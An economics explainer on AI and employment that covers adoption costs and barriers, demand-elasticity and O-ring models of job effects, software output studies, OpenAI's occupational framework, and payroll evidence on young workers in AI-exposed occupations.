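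### What keeps capable AI out of a job

A firm has to compare the cost of a person with the cost of using AI, including the failures. Suppose an AI attempt costs *a*, checking it costs *c*, and a person redoes any failures at the usual cost *h*. If the AI's success rate is *s*, the firm saves money when:

a + c < s × h

Suppose an insurer pays a clerk $10 to write a letter, and an AI can write one for 50 cents that is acceptable 90 percent of the time. If checking each AI letter costs $2.50, the insurer spends $3 per letter to save an average of $9 in clerk time. With checking at $9, it spends $9.50 to save the same amount, and would only break even if the AI were free.

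The price of AI still gives freelance designers and animators some protection. On the Remote Labor Index, the agent runs needed to get one acceptable project can cost more than hiring a freelancer. Better models should weaken this protection because they fail less often, though they may also be used for longer, more expensive work.

The need to check AI's output slows adoption, which benefits compliance officers more than some other workers. Only 7.9 percent of workers who check documents for accuracy or compliance use AI to do it, compared with a predicted 27.6 percent. A more reliable model reduces this checking only once the firm has enough evidence of its reliability to check a sample of the results instead of every one.

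Integration is a bigger obstacle to automating a claims clerk's work. The AI needs the policy, the payment history and the claim form, which may be in three old systems that don't exchange data. Models that can operate ordinary software reduce the need to connect those systems, but they still need permission to read the records. A hospital, for example, has to decide that sharing patient data with the AI is lawful and safe, which protects medical secretaries from automation even where the technical problem is easy.

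Liability matters most where a mistake can badly hurt someone, as when a nurse assesses a patient. Only 4.2 percent of workers who evaluate patients' or clients' conditions use AI to do it. Better models would make fewer mistakes, but hospitals and their insurers would still need to know who pays for the rest. They may accept that risk more readily as records of AI's errors accumulate.

Licensing rules can keep AI from taking over a task no matter how capable it is. For example, the law generally allows only doctors and other licensed professionals to prescribe, and only lawmakers or regulators can change that. This protects the jobs of the people who sign prescriptions more than those of the staff who prepare the paperwork. If one doctor can approve files that AI has prepared, a clinic may be able to follow the rule with fewer assistants.

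Finally, some customers want to deal with a person. A psychotherapist's client may value being understood by another person, which better AI advice would not replace. A better model could, however, satisfy a caller who asks for a human agent because the automated one couldn't fix a bill. This barrier to adoption therefore gives call centre workers less lasting protection than it gives therapists.

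### The adoption curve and the personal computer

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Bick and colleagues' model of adoption helps explain why. Each worker adopts AI for a task once the benefit exceeds that worker's own cost of adopting it, such as the time needed to learn it. If most people's costs are near the middle of the range, a steadily improving technology first wins over a few enthusiasts, then the large middle group, and finally the reluctant. A common formula for such a curve is:

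adoption = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

K is the ceiling, r sets the speed, t is the date, and m is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling.

The share of firms that will eventually use AI is hard to estimate from early data. If every firm eventually does, the rise from 17.3 to 24.6 percent in the Census survey implies that about 47 percent will use it in autumn 2028 and nearly all by the mid-2030s. If only half ever do, the same rise implies that adoption is already near its halfway point and will reach about 40 percent in autumn 2028. The two projections differ by only seven percentage points after two years but by almost 50 after ten.

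Firms have recently predicted their AI use over the next six months more accurately than they did in 2023. That year, they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 percent, according to a government study reported by TechInformed. Their recent predictions were slightly too low. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December and May, 20 to 23 percent of firms expected to use AI within six months. By early October, 24.6 percent were using it.

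The personal computer is a good comparison because the Real-Time Population Survey modelled its questions on ones the US government asked about computers between 1984 and 2003. Generative AI reached about 44 percent of workers in a third of the time personal computers took. It was easier to start using, though, because most people could open a chatbot on a device they already had, while an employer had to buy and install each computer.

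Firms invested heavily in computers in the 1980s, but SIEPR dates the measurable economic returns to the late 1990s. Firms first had to buy business software, retrain staff and reorganise their work. Fast early adoption of AI therefore doesn't mean that firms will reorganise around it quickly.

### Will agents shorten the wait?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that workplaces won't adopt AI quickly. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the slower process of people and institutions changing how they work. Electric motors, for example, brought factories large gains only after owners redesigned buildings and production around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because safety rules and caution limit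 how quickly anyone can experiment.

The opposing argument is that workplaces need to reorganise less for agents than they did for earlier machines. An employer can give an agent an account, files and written instructions, much as it would a new employee, and keep its existing software. Agents can also help with the reorganisation by writing software that connects old systems. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 32 percent of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying a software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents.

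Agents may not be easy to introduce. In the same survey, the share of large organisations expanding their use of agents rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year, but the share of smaller ones stayed at 22 percent. If reorganisation were the main obstacle and agents removed it, small firms should have kept pace, because they have less to reorganise. They may instead lack the money or technical staff. Epoch AI's trials on its own staff's tasks showed that quality is also still a problem.

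The argument that adoption will be fast is strongest where cost and integration are the main barriers, as in programming and much of claims processing. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that it will be slow is stronger for prescribing and nursing, where making an agent cheaper or more capable doesn't determine who may do the work or who is liable for it. The average speed of adoption could therefore be a poor guide to the speed in any one occupation.

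New firms could also speed up adoption, even if established firms don't reorganise. An established insurer may need years to change its systems and the jobs around them, while a new one can design its claims department around agents from the start. The new insurer would still need a licence and customers, but it could handle claims with fewer clerks. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms use AI more, and they point out that their survey can't include firms that don't exist yet. Executives' forecasts for their own companies would miss both the people such firms hire and the jobs cut at older competitors that lose business to them.

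## How automated tasks change the number of jobs

The earlier claims clerk example assumed that lower premiums raised the number of claims by 10 percent, so the insurer kept 67 clerks instead of 61. A simple formula linking cost, price and demand replaces that assumption.

### The employment formula

If AI takes over a share *s* of the labour time in an occupation at negligible cost, each unit of output needs only 1 − *s* times as much labour as before. If labour is the only cost and prices fall in line with costs, the price drops to 1 − *s* times its old level.

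The price elasticity of demand, *e*, is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1 percent. If it is the same at every price, customers now buy (1 − s)^(−e) times as much. Employment is the labour per unit multiplied by the number of units:

employment = (1 − s) × (1 − s)^(−e) = (1 − s)^(1 − e)

A result of 1 means employment doesn't change. If AI takes over half the work, the price halves. At an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy 41 percent more and employment falls by 29 percent. At an elasticity of 1, they buy twice as much and employment stays the same. At 1.5, they buy 2.8 times as much and employment rises by 41 percent.

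AI usually costs something. If *c* is its cost as a fraction of the labour cost it replaces, the formula becomes:

employment = (1 − s) × [(1 − s) + s × c]^(−e)

| Price elasticity | Change in jobs if AI is free | Change if AI costs 20% of the labour it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −29% | −35% |
| 1 | none | −17% |
| 1.5 | +41% | +8% |

More expensive AI is worse for employment here because firms still replace half the labour but cut prices less. The elasticity needed to keep employment steady rises from 1 to about 1.36. In practice, though, a higher cost would discourage some firms from automating, which would reduce *s* and protect some jobs.

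### One case from exposure to jobs

Take an occupation in which AI could do tasks that fill 60 percent of working time. AI succeeds at 65 percent of this work, and firms that do 40 percent of the occupation's work have adopted it. The share of labour time automated is:

s = 0.60 × 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.156

If AI is free and the elasticity is 0.5, employment in an occupation that is 60 percent exposed falls to 0.844^0.5, or 0.92 of its old level, a loss of about 8 percent. With an elasticity of 1.5, employment would rise by about 9 percent.

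The three inputs are invented, and the result depends on these assumptions:

- AI costs nothing, and neither do failed attempts. Nobody spends time checking results, and a person redoes the failures in the usual time.
- The success rate and the adoption rate are the same for every exposed task.
- The occupation's labour is the only cost of the product, and customers receive the whole saving.
- Wages, quality and customers' incomes stay the same.
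- The elasticity stays the same however far the price falls.
- Employers turn all the saved time into fewer posts, and nobody works shorter hours.
- The remaining tasks take as long as before, and people get no new ones.

If checking each attempt takes a quarter of the time the task used to take, that alone lowers *s* from 0.156 to 0.096 and the job loss from 8 percent to 5 percent.

The assumption that labour is the only cost matters even more. Suppose claims clerks' wages make up a tenth of the price of an insurance policy. If free AI does half the clerks' work, the price can fall by only 5 percent. Even at an elasticity of 1.5, the insurer sells just 8 percent more policies and needs 46 percent fewer clerks. Growing demand therefore does little to protect workers whose wages are a small part of the product's price, including many office support workers.

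The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a review in which AI usually raised productivity by 20 to 60 percent in controlled studies and by 15 to 30 percent in most workplace experiments. A worker who produces 30 percent more per hour needs 23 percent less time for each unit, so the workplace range corresponds to an *s* of 0.13 to 0.23. These gains are on particular tasks, so the time saved across a whole job would be smaller.

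### How demand changes over time

In manufacturing, automation and job growth went together for a long time. Bessen, in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, points out that employment in the US textile, steel and car industries grew for more decades than it shrank, even though productivity rose quickly throughout. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, uses two centuries of data to argue that the elasticity of demand changed. Lower prices brought in many new buyers at first, but once most people had about as much cloth as they wanted, further automation cut jobs.

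The formula shows how such a reversal could happen. If the price halves while the elasticity is 1.5, employment rises by 41 percent. If the price halves again after the elasticity has dropped to 0.5, employment falls by 29 percent, returning to its original level. A third halving at the same elasticity leaves it 29 percent below that level. An occupation that grows during the first years of AI could therefore shrink later, even if AI's effect on the work itself stays the same.

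A computer simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) gives a less favourable result than the formula. In the model, firms can fill whole positions with either people or AI workers. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5 and by 0.7 points at 4. At 8, the effect is too small to distinguish from zero. AI does about a third of the work at every elasticity, but when firms can grow, it mostly fills new positions instead of replacing people.

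The simulated job losses at an elasticity of 1.5 conflict with the simple rule that employment grows whenever the elasticity exceeds 1. That rule holds only if AI is free and firms adjust without friction. The simulation also shows that layoffs can be a poor measure of displacement. Employment at that elasticity falls by 21.6 people on average, and reduced hiring accounts for 13 of them.

### Bottlenecks and the O-ring model

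The formula assumes that automating one task doesn't affect the others. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) drops that assumption. The name comes from a 1993 theory of production by the economist Michael Kremer, who named it after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this theory, output depends on the qualities of all the steps multiplied together, so a very good result on one step cannot make up for a complete failure on another.

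In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a worker divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks. The quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, and output is the product of these qualities. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker can spend more time on the rest. If a job has five tasks that take eight hours each and AI takes over two, the worker has 13.3 hours for each of the other three, and the quality of each rises by two thirds. If AI does its two tasks as well as the worker did, output rises to about 4.6 times its old level (1.67³).

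*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, on the newsletter aleximas, works through the general case. With *n* tasks, of which AI takes over *k*, output rises if:

AI quality ÷ worker's earlier quality > ((n − k) / n)^((n − k) / k)

In the example, the right-hand side is about 0.46, so output would not fall even if AI did its tasks only about 46% as well as the worker did. Partial automation can therefore make a worker more valuable by freeing time for the bottleneck tasks that AI cannot yet do. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate displacement in jobs like this, because the scores add up tasks as if they were independent.

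The gain depends heavily on assuming that doubling the time spent on a task doubles the quality of the work. A claims clerk with ten more hours for disputed claims would probably handle them better, but not in proportion to the added time, and might run out of disputes. Higher output per worker also doesn't guarantee jobs, because if demand barely grows, an insurer can get the same output from fewer clerks.

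According to the newsletter, jobs with few tasks are also at greater risk. If AI takes over one task out of 20, the employer still needs a person for the other 19. If driving is nearly the whole job, a reliable self-driving lorry replaces the driver. A firm also has more reason to spend $10 million on automating the last human task in a job than on automating one of many, because only automating the last task eliminates the wage. On this view, long-haul lorry drivers are at greater risk than management consultants, even though consultants are more exposed to AI.

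The number of tasks in a job partly depends on who writes the list. Dividing "driving" into motorway driving, reversing into a depot and dealing with breakdowns would make a lorry driver's job look safer without changing the work. A reader of the newsletter also raised the concern that jobs with many tasks could disappear abruptly. Workers would become increasingly valuable until only a few human tasks were left, and then firms would have a strong incentive to automate those too. If so, rising demand for an occupation is not good evidence that its jobs are safe.

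### Why automation can come in jumps

The effort of checking AI's work can also cause sudden changes. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies work that consists of steps in a fixed order. AI can do several neighbouring steps in a chain, and a person then checks only the final result, however long the chain is. But each extra step is another chance for something to go wrong.

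Consider an invented report with three steps that each take a person an hour. A check takes 15 minutes. If a person checks every step, only the failed steps need redoing. If a person checks only the end, a failure anywhere means redoing all three. The average human time per report is:

| AI's success rate per step | Checking every step | Checking only the end |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 81 minutes | 103 minutes |
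| 90% | 63 minutes | 64 minutes |
| 95% | 54 minutes | 41 minutes |
| 99% | 47 minutes | 20 minutes |

The firm does better by checking every step until AI's success rate reaches about 90 percent, after which it saves time by letting AI work through the whole chain. Raising the success rate from 80 to 90 percent saves 18 minutes per report, while raising it from 90 to 99 percent saves 43. An employer could therefore see modest savings from AI for some time, then reorganise the work quickly after a small improvement in reliability. It might even give AI a step that people do better, because handing over to a person mid-chain would require an extra check.

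The researchers compared these predictions with data on which steps people use AI for. They took the order of steps from business processes documented by practitioners, and used a language model to order the tasks in O*NET occupations. In both data sets, steps done with AI were adjacent more often than expected by chance. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, people used AI less in those where the exposed steps were scattered. AI could therefore save very different amounts of labour in two occupations with the same exposure score. These are correlations, and similar tasks may be adjacent for other reasons. However, the researchers also found that AI was more likely to do a given kind of step if it also did the neighbouring steps.

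### What happened to software output

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because developers adopted AI early and leave records of each stage of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier. The effect is smaller at the later stages:

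| Measure of output | Level after adopting all three kinds of AI tool (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (recorded sets of code changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose more with each generation of tools, by 40 percent with autocomplete, 140 percent with agents that work alongside the developer and 180 percent with agents that work alone. Releases rose by only 30 percent because people still had to review, combine and launch the work.

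The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it. This measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other, and at zero the two would be as inseparable as left and right shoes. In a simplified version with one AI stage and one human stage of equal weight, output is:

output = [0.5 × (AI output)^(−3) + 0.5 × (human effort)^(−3)]^(−1/3)

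If human effort stays at 1, even unlimited AI-written code raises output by only 26 percent. More human review, or AI that does some of the review, would raise that limit.

The employment formula's result depends heavily on how output is measured. If a developer's output is measured in commits, each unit needs 64 percent less labour than before, and an elasticity of 0.5 implies a 40 percent fall in employment. With releases, each unit needs 23 percent less labour, and the implied fall is 12 percent. The right figure may lie in between, because a release today could contain more features than one from 2022. Demirer, Musolff and Yang could measure quality only indirectly, and their data leave out most software that companies write for their own use.

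They also looked for extra demand in four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. More of the new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. Many apps were already free, so AI couldn't make them much cheaper for users, and people have limited time to try new ones. Demand from businesses that pay for custom software could respond quite differently.

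*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked for twice as many completed pull requests per engineer within a year. Average pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The estimated gain was 46 percent when developers were compared with colleagues in the same month to remove company-wide trends. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022, but the 12 percent increase in older ones was not statistically significant.

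The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality, although some defects take longer to appear.

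The increase in pull requests is similar to the one across GitHub, but the study didn't measure whether the company shipped or sold twice as much. The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limits on developers' use of the tools. Over nine months, monthly spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, so AI spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

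### Effects beyond one occupation

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo divide the effects of automation on labour demand into three. The displacement effect is the loss of work when machines take over tasks. The productivity effect is the extra demand for labour that comes from lower costs, in the same industry or in others. For example, claims clerks who lose their jobs may find work elsewhere, partly because people who save on insurance spend the money on other things. The reinstatement effect is the extra demand for labour that comes from new tasks for people to do.

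In the employment formula, the factor 1 − s is the displacement effect, and the growth in sales is the part of the productivity effect that stays within the occupation. New tasks would add labour back. If AI takes over half the work but each unit of output needs new human tasks equal to a fifth of the old labour, labour per unit falls to 0.7 of its old level instead of 0.5. At an elasticity of 0.5, employment then falls by 16 percent instead of 29.

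The productivity effect can be small even when displacement is large. In *Automation*, a review of the research, Restrepo (2023) calls technologies "so-so" if they replace workers but save little money. If AI takes over half an occupation's work at 90 percent of the labour cost, the price falls by only 5 percent. Employment then drops by 46 percent, even if the price elasticity of demand is 1.5. AI that barely saves money can therefore be worse for workers than AI that does the same tasks at a much lower cost.

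New tasks do not always appear quickly enough to replace the work that automation removes. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) attributes the slower growth of US employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker creation of new tasks, and slower productivity growth. These effects were inferred from industry data, without observing the new tasks directly. AI may also be able to do some new tasks as soon as they appear.

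Employment at firms that adopt AI is a poor guide to AI's effect on total employment. Restrepo's review reports that firms adopting automation often grow faster than their competitors, and explains that this would happen even if total employment fell. An insurer that automates first can cut its prices, win customers and hire staff while its rivals lose business and jobs. A European Central Bank analysis of a 2025 survey found that firms using AI intensively were more likely to be hiring, but this too could happen while total employment fell.

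### OpenAI's four paths for jobs

In April 2026, OpenAI's economic research team tried to combine exposure with demand for nearly every US occupation. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) starts with Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings and adds two judgements about each occupation. The first is human necessity, which is whether the work needs a person because it is physical, because someone must be legally accountable, or because its value depends on a relationship. The second is the price elasticity of demand.

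In *The AI jobs transition framework for the EU* (Richmond, 2026), occupations with exposure below 50 percent face less immediate change. Above that level, an occupation is on the growth path if the estimated rise in demand outweighs the labour saved. The others are mostly classed as "reorganise" if a person remains necessary and "high automation risk" if not. The US version sets the exposure threshold slightly differently, at roughly 15 hours in a 40-hour week.

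| Path | US jobs | EU jobs | Examples from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | 14% | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers, proofreaders |
| Reorganise | 24% | 27% | Lawyers, accountants, teachers |
| Grow with AI | 12% | 12% | Tutors, personal financial advisers |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 47% | Electricians, plumbers, roofers |

Richmond states that these are not forecasts of job losses. The "reorganise" group could lose jobs too, since a law firm may still need a lawyer to sign each contract but need fewer lawyers to prepare them. The two groups in which employment could fall together hold 42 percent of US jobs. The consultancy BCG, which also models task automation and product demand, estimates that AI could eliminate 10 to 15 percent of US jobs in five years or more.

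OpenAI sells the AI in question and has an interest in how governments see its effects on jobs. Its figures are inconsistent. The US report covers 153.7 million jobs in its text but 147.9 million in its flowchart. *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), OpenAI's web summary, gives about 148 million in the text and 152 million in the chart. The US report also gives the "reorganise" share as 25 percent in one place. These differences change the number of jobs at high risk by only about a million, from 26.6 to 27.7 million.

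The elasticities are a more serious weakness because nobody has measured them for most occupations. OpenAI had its model GPT-5.4 estimate how much more customers would buy over two to three years if the price fell by 10 percent. The model's estimates for teachers ranged from 0.3 to 0.45, while a study of Wisconsin teachers that Richmond cites as a comparison found 0.72. The median for European occupations was about 0.7. With that elasticity, free AI that does half the work would cut employment by 19 percent.

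OpenAI's treatment of software developers shows how much an occupation's predicted path depends on these estimates. The report lists developers among the occupations with the most elastic demand, which should favour the growth path. The web summary, however, gives them as an example of jobs that will reorganise, a path for occupations where demand grows too little to absorb the time saved.

Richmond tests the framework against records of ChatGPT use and reports about three times as much use in high-risk jobs as in those facing less immediate change. Most of this difference comes from exposure, which covers 90 percent of working time in high-risk jobs and 27 percent in the others. People use ChatGPT for a similar share of the exposed work, about 26 percent in high-risk jobs and 23 percent in the least affected group. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether human necessity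 and demand improve the predictions.

The framework also assumes that each occupation keeps its present tasks. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* reports that 43.5 percent of occupation-specific work messages to ChatGPT concern tasks that traditionally belong to an occupation other than the user's. If a shop owner uses AI to design a poster, a graphic designer may lose a commission even though no design firm has automated anything.

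## Employment in exposed occupations since 2022

AI has not caused mass unemployment in the United States. The unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025 (Berger 2026, *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*). But in a large sample of US payroll records, employment of people in their early twenties has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown in the others. Researchers disagree about how much of that difference AI has caused.

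### The US labour market as a whole

US payrolls fell by 6,000 jobs in November, but grew by an average of 58,000 a month over six months. Growth that slow is now enough to reduce unemployment slightly, because few new people are looking for work, though it would once have raised fears of a recession. On the best available figures, the labour force grew by 337,000 in the past year, compared with more than a million the year before. Among people of prime working age, 80.7 percent had a job.

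These totals put an upper limit on the harm AI can have done so far, but they don't measure its effect. If an insurer stops hiring claims clerks and the people it would have hired become care workers instead, the unemployment rate stays the same. A small group can also lose jobs without noticeably changing the national rate. To detect either change, researchers need data on who works in which occupation.

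### A 19 percent gap among young workers

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, use records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million US workers. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They sorted occupations into fifths by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores, then compared employment in each fifth with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. For workers aged 22 to 25, the result was:

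| Occupations | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 100 | 89 |
| Three least exposed fifths | 100 | 110 |

Employment in the exposed occupations reached 89, while employment in the rest reached 110. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 ÷ 110 = 0.81).

Employment in the exposed occupations fell by 11 percent, and the rest of the 19 percent gap comes from growth in the other occupations. The gap therefore doesn't measure the share of jobs that young people lost. A shortage of builders or care workers that drew more young people into those jobs would widen it even if AI had no effect.

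Older workers show no comparable gap. In the two most exposed fifths of occupations, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent. Across all ages, employment rose by about 6 percent in the whole sample and about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth.

A large employment gap among young workers barely shows in total employment because they made up less than a tenth of the sample. The two most exposed fifths of occupations accounted for 57 percent of young workers' jobs in November 2022, so a shortfall of 21 index points there equals at most 0.57 × 0.21 × 0.10, or 1.2 percent of all jobs in the sample. Some of the people missing from those jobs will also have found work elsewhere.

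The gap is growing, but more slowly than headlines about the study suggest. By a simple measure, it widened from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. The 13 percent relative decline reported in the study's first version, from August 2025, isn't directly comparable because it came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm.

### Fewer hires, not more departures

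Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted a hire whenever a worker who had not been on a firm's payroll the month before appeared on it, and a separation whenever a worker disappeared from it. Separation rates have fallen since 2022 in both exposed and less exposed occupations. Among young workers, they fell at least as much in the most exposed fifth of occupations as in the least exposed fifth. The difference in young workers' employment comes from hiring, which weakened more in exposed occupations.

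As at the hypothetical insurer that did not replace departing claims clerks, the loss falls on applicants, so counting layoffs would miss it.

The losses also vary with how people use AI. The researchers used Anthropic's data on Claude to measure total, automated and complementary use in each occupation, then included all three measures in one regression. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in automated use. Total use and complementary use had no statistically significant association with employment at that age. The association with automated use shrinks with age, and among workers over 40, complementary use is associated with slightly higher employment.

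Employment losses depend on the type of AI use, which is the study's best evidence that AI plays a part, because neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce that pattern. This is still a correlation, since people may give AI the same standardised tasks that employers were already moving abroad or to ordinary software.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which recent graduates learn from courses and textbooks, but complements the tacit knowledge that experienced workers gain through practice. They had a language model rate 7,514 job titles for both kinds of knowledge. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, while older workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. After the researchers adjusted for the share of workers with degrees, only the result for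 tacit knowledge remained statistically significant.

### Trends that began before ChatGPT

If AI caused the decline, it should have begun only after people could use AI. Frank and colleagues tested this with monthly unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025. They estimated the chance that a worker in each of 22 broad occupational groups was claiming benefits. That chance is usually lower in exposed occupations, but it began rising in them in early 2022, months before ChatGPT launched. It then levelled off in the quarters after the launch, when the spread of AI should have pushed it higher.

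In a study of 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles, graduates of 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier classes to start in highly exposed jobs, and this shortfall began before ChatGPT was released. The same classes were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs, so their difficulties were not limited to work that AI can do.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that employment in more and less exposed occupations was already following different trends. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, as the pandemic hit in-person work harder. It has since fallen by about 30 points. They attribute roughly 13 of those points to the end of the pandemic boom, which had returned relative employment to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022. The other 17 points took it below that level,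 so a return to normal does not explain them.

The two sets of findings partly measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Unemployment insurance mainly covers people who have lost a job. Graduates who haven't found work often can't claim it, so a hiring freeze could continue for years while claims stay flat. The LinkedIn data do cover graduates, but they only include jobs that started by the end of December 2024, so they miss the latest widening of the payroll gap.

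Frank and colleagues make a strong case against treating everything that happened after November 2022 as an effect of ChatGPT. AI can't have started a decline that began before it was widely used, but it could still be one reason the decline continued after the pandemic boom had fully reversed.

### Interest rates, remote work and education

Several other changes affected office work at about the same time as AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of them by adding occupational characteristics to a regression. The estimates below compare employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations with that in the least exposed fifth. They differ slightly from the 19 percent because that figure compares the two most exposed fifths with the other three.

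| Adjustment | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

**Interest rates.** The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. When Frank and colleagues let rates affect exposed occupations differently from others in their model of unemployment claims, exposure had no statistically significant additional effect after the release. In the payroll data, however, adjusting for interest rates barely changes the results.

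Both tests have weaknesses. Frank and colleagues' method would attribute to interest rates the effect of anything else that hit the same occupations at the same time, such as the end of the technology industry's pandemic hiring boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a measure of how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, which mostly reflects goods production and may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. The gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall, which supports Brynjolfsson and colleagues' position.

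A 2022 change in US tax law also made software developers more expensive to employ. It can't explain much of the gap, because the gap hardly changes when the researchers leave out computer occupations and shrinks only slightly when they leave out technology firms.

Using online career profiles and job adverts, Lambert and Schindler concluded that remote work explains the fall in entry-level hiring better than AI does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with payroll records and got the opposite result. When they included both factors, the association with AI exposure became stronger and the one with remote work mostly disappeared. The two teams defined junior workers differently, one by the seniority of the role and the other by age. This may account for some of the disagreement, but the rest is unexplained and the question remains open.

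Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees roughly halves the main estimate, from −17.9 to −9.1 points. The smaller figure is also less certain, with a 95 percent range of about −19 to +1. In the sample that starts in 2021, the adjusted estimate is −5.9 points and is not statistically significant.

Whether this adjustment improves the estimate depends on why graduates are struggling. If the reasons are unrelated to AI, such as pandemic disruption to their education, the adjusted estimate is better, because the unadjusted one wrongly counts their difficulties as an effect of AI. But if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

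The data can't separate any effect of AI exposure well from the problems of graduates, because in the least exposed fifth of occupations, graduates never make up more than 35 percent of workers. In occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, so the problems of graduates can't be the whole explanation. In occupations where most workers have degrees, however, employment of young people declined with little difference by exposure, which suggests that graduates face a wider problem too.

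The economists Rodgers and Kassens describe a "low-hire, low-fire" economy, in which firms keep their staff but recruit few people. This hurts first-time job seekers most, whether or not AI is involved. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) also names the low hiring rate as a major cause of young graduates' difficulties, and finds no large AI-related job losses in high-tech industries.

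Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so people tend to enter them at 22 or later, when a slump would hurt most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore checked 18- to 21-year-olds and jobs that don't require a degree, where this difference is smaller, and found a similar gap. Higher Ed Dive reports that Rodgers and Kassens do give AI some role, attributing about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for the skills that AI jobs need. That would mean employers are asking more of applicants rather than using AI to do the work applicants would have done.

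### How well the payroll sample represents the country

The American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, shows a much weaker pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the two sources for 2022 to 2024, the period that both cover. The figures show how much further young workers' employment fell, or how much less it grew, in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed:

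| Sector | Government survey | ADP payroll data |
|---|---|---|
| Professional services, information and finance | −21.3 points | −23.1 points |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| Leisure and other services | −1.5 | −8.0 |
| Goods production | +5.7 | −3.7 |
| Education, health and public administration | +24.5 | −7.4 |
| All sectors | −1.9 | −13.2 |

The sources give similar results for professional services, information and finance, where much of the exposed work is. These industries employ 34 percent of the young workers in the ADP sample but only about 22 percent in the government survey, so they affect the payroll result more. The sources differ most for schools, hospitals and government offices. Part of that difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights survey answers to match the population. Without the weights, the overall gap widens from 1.9 to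 4.2 points, still far below 13.2.

The payroll figure probably overstates the national gap because the ADP sample leans towards large firms and exposed occupations. The sample also can't show whether young people moved to employers outside it, such as new businesses.

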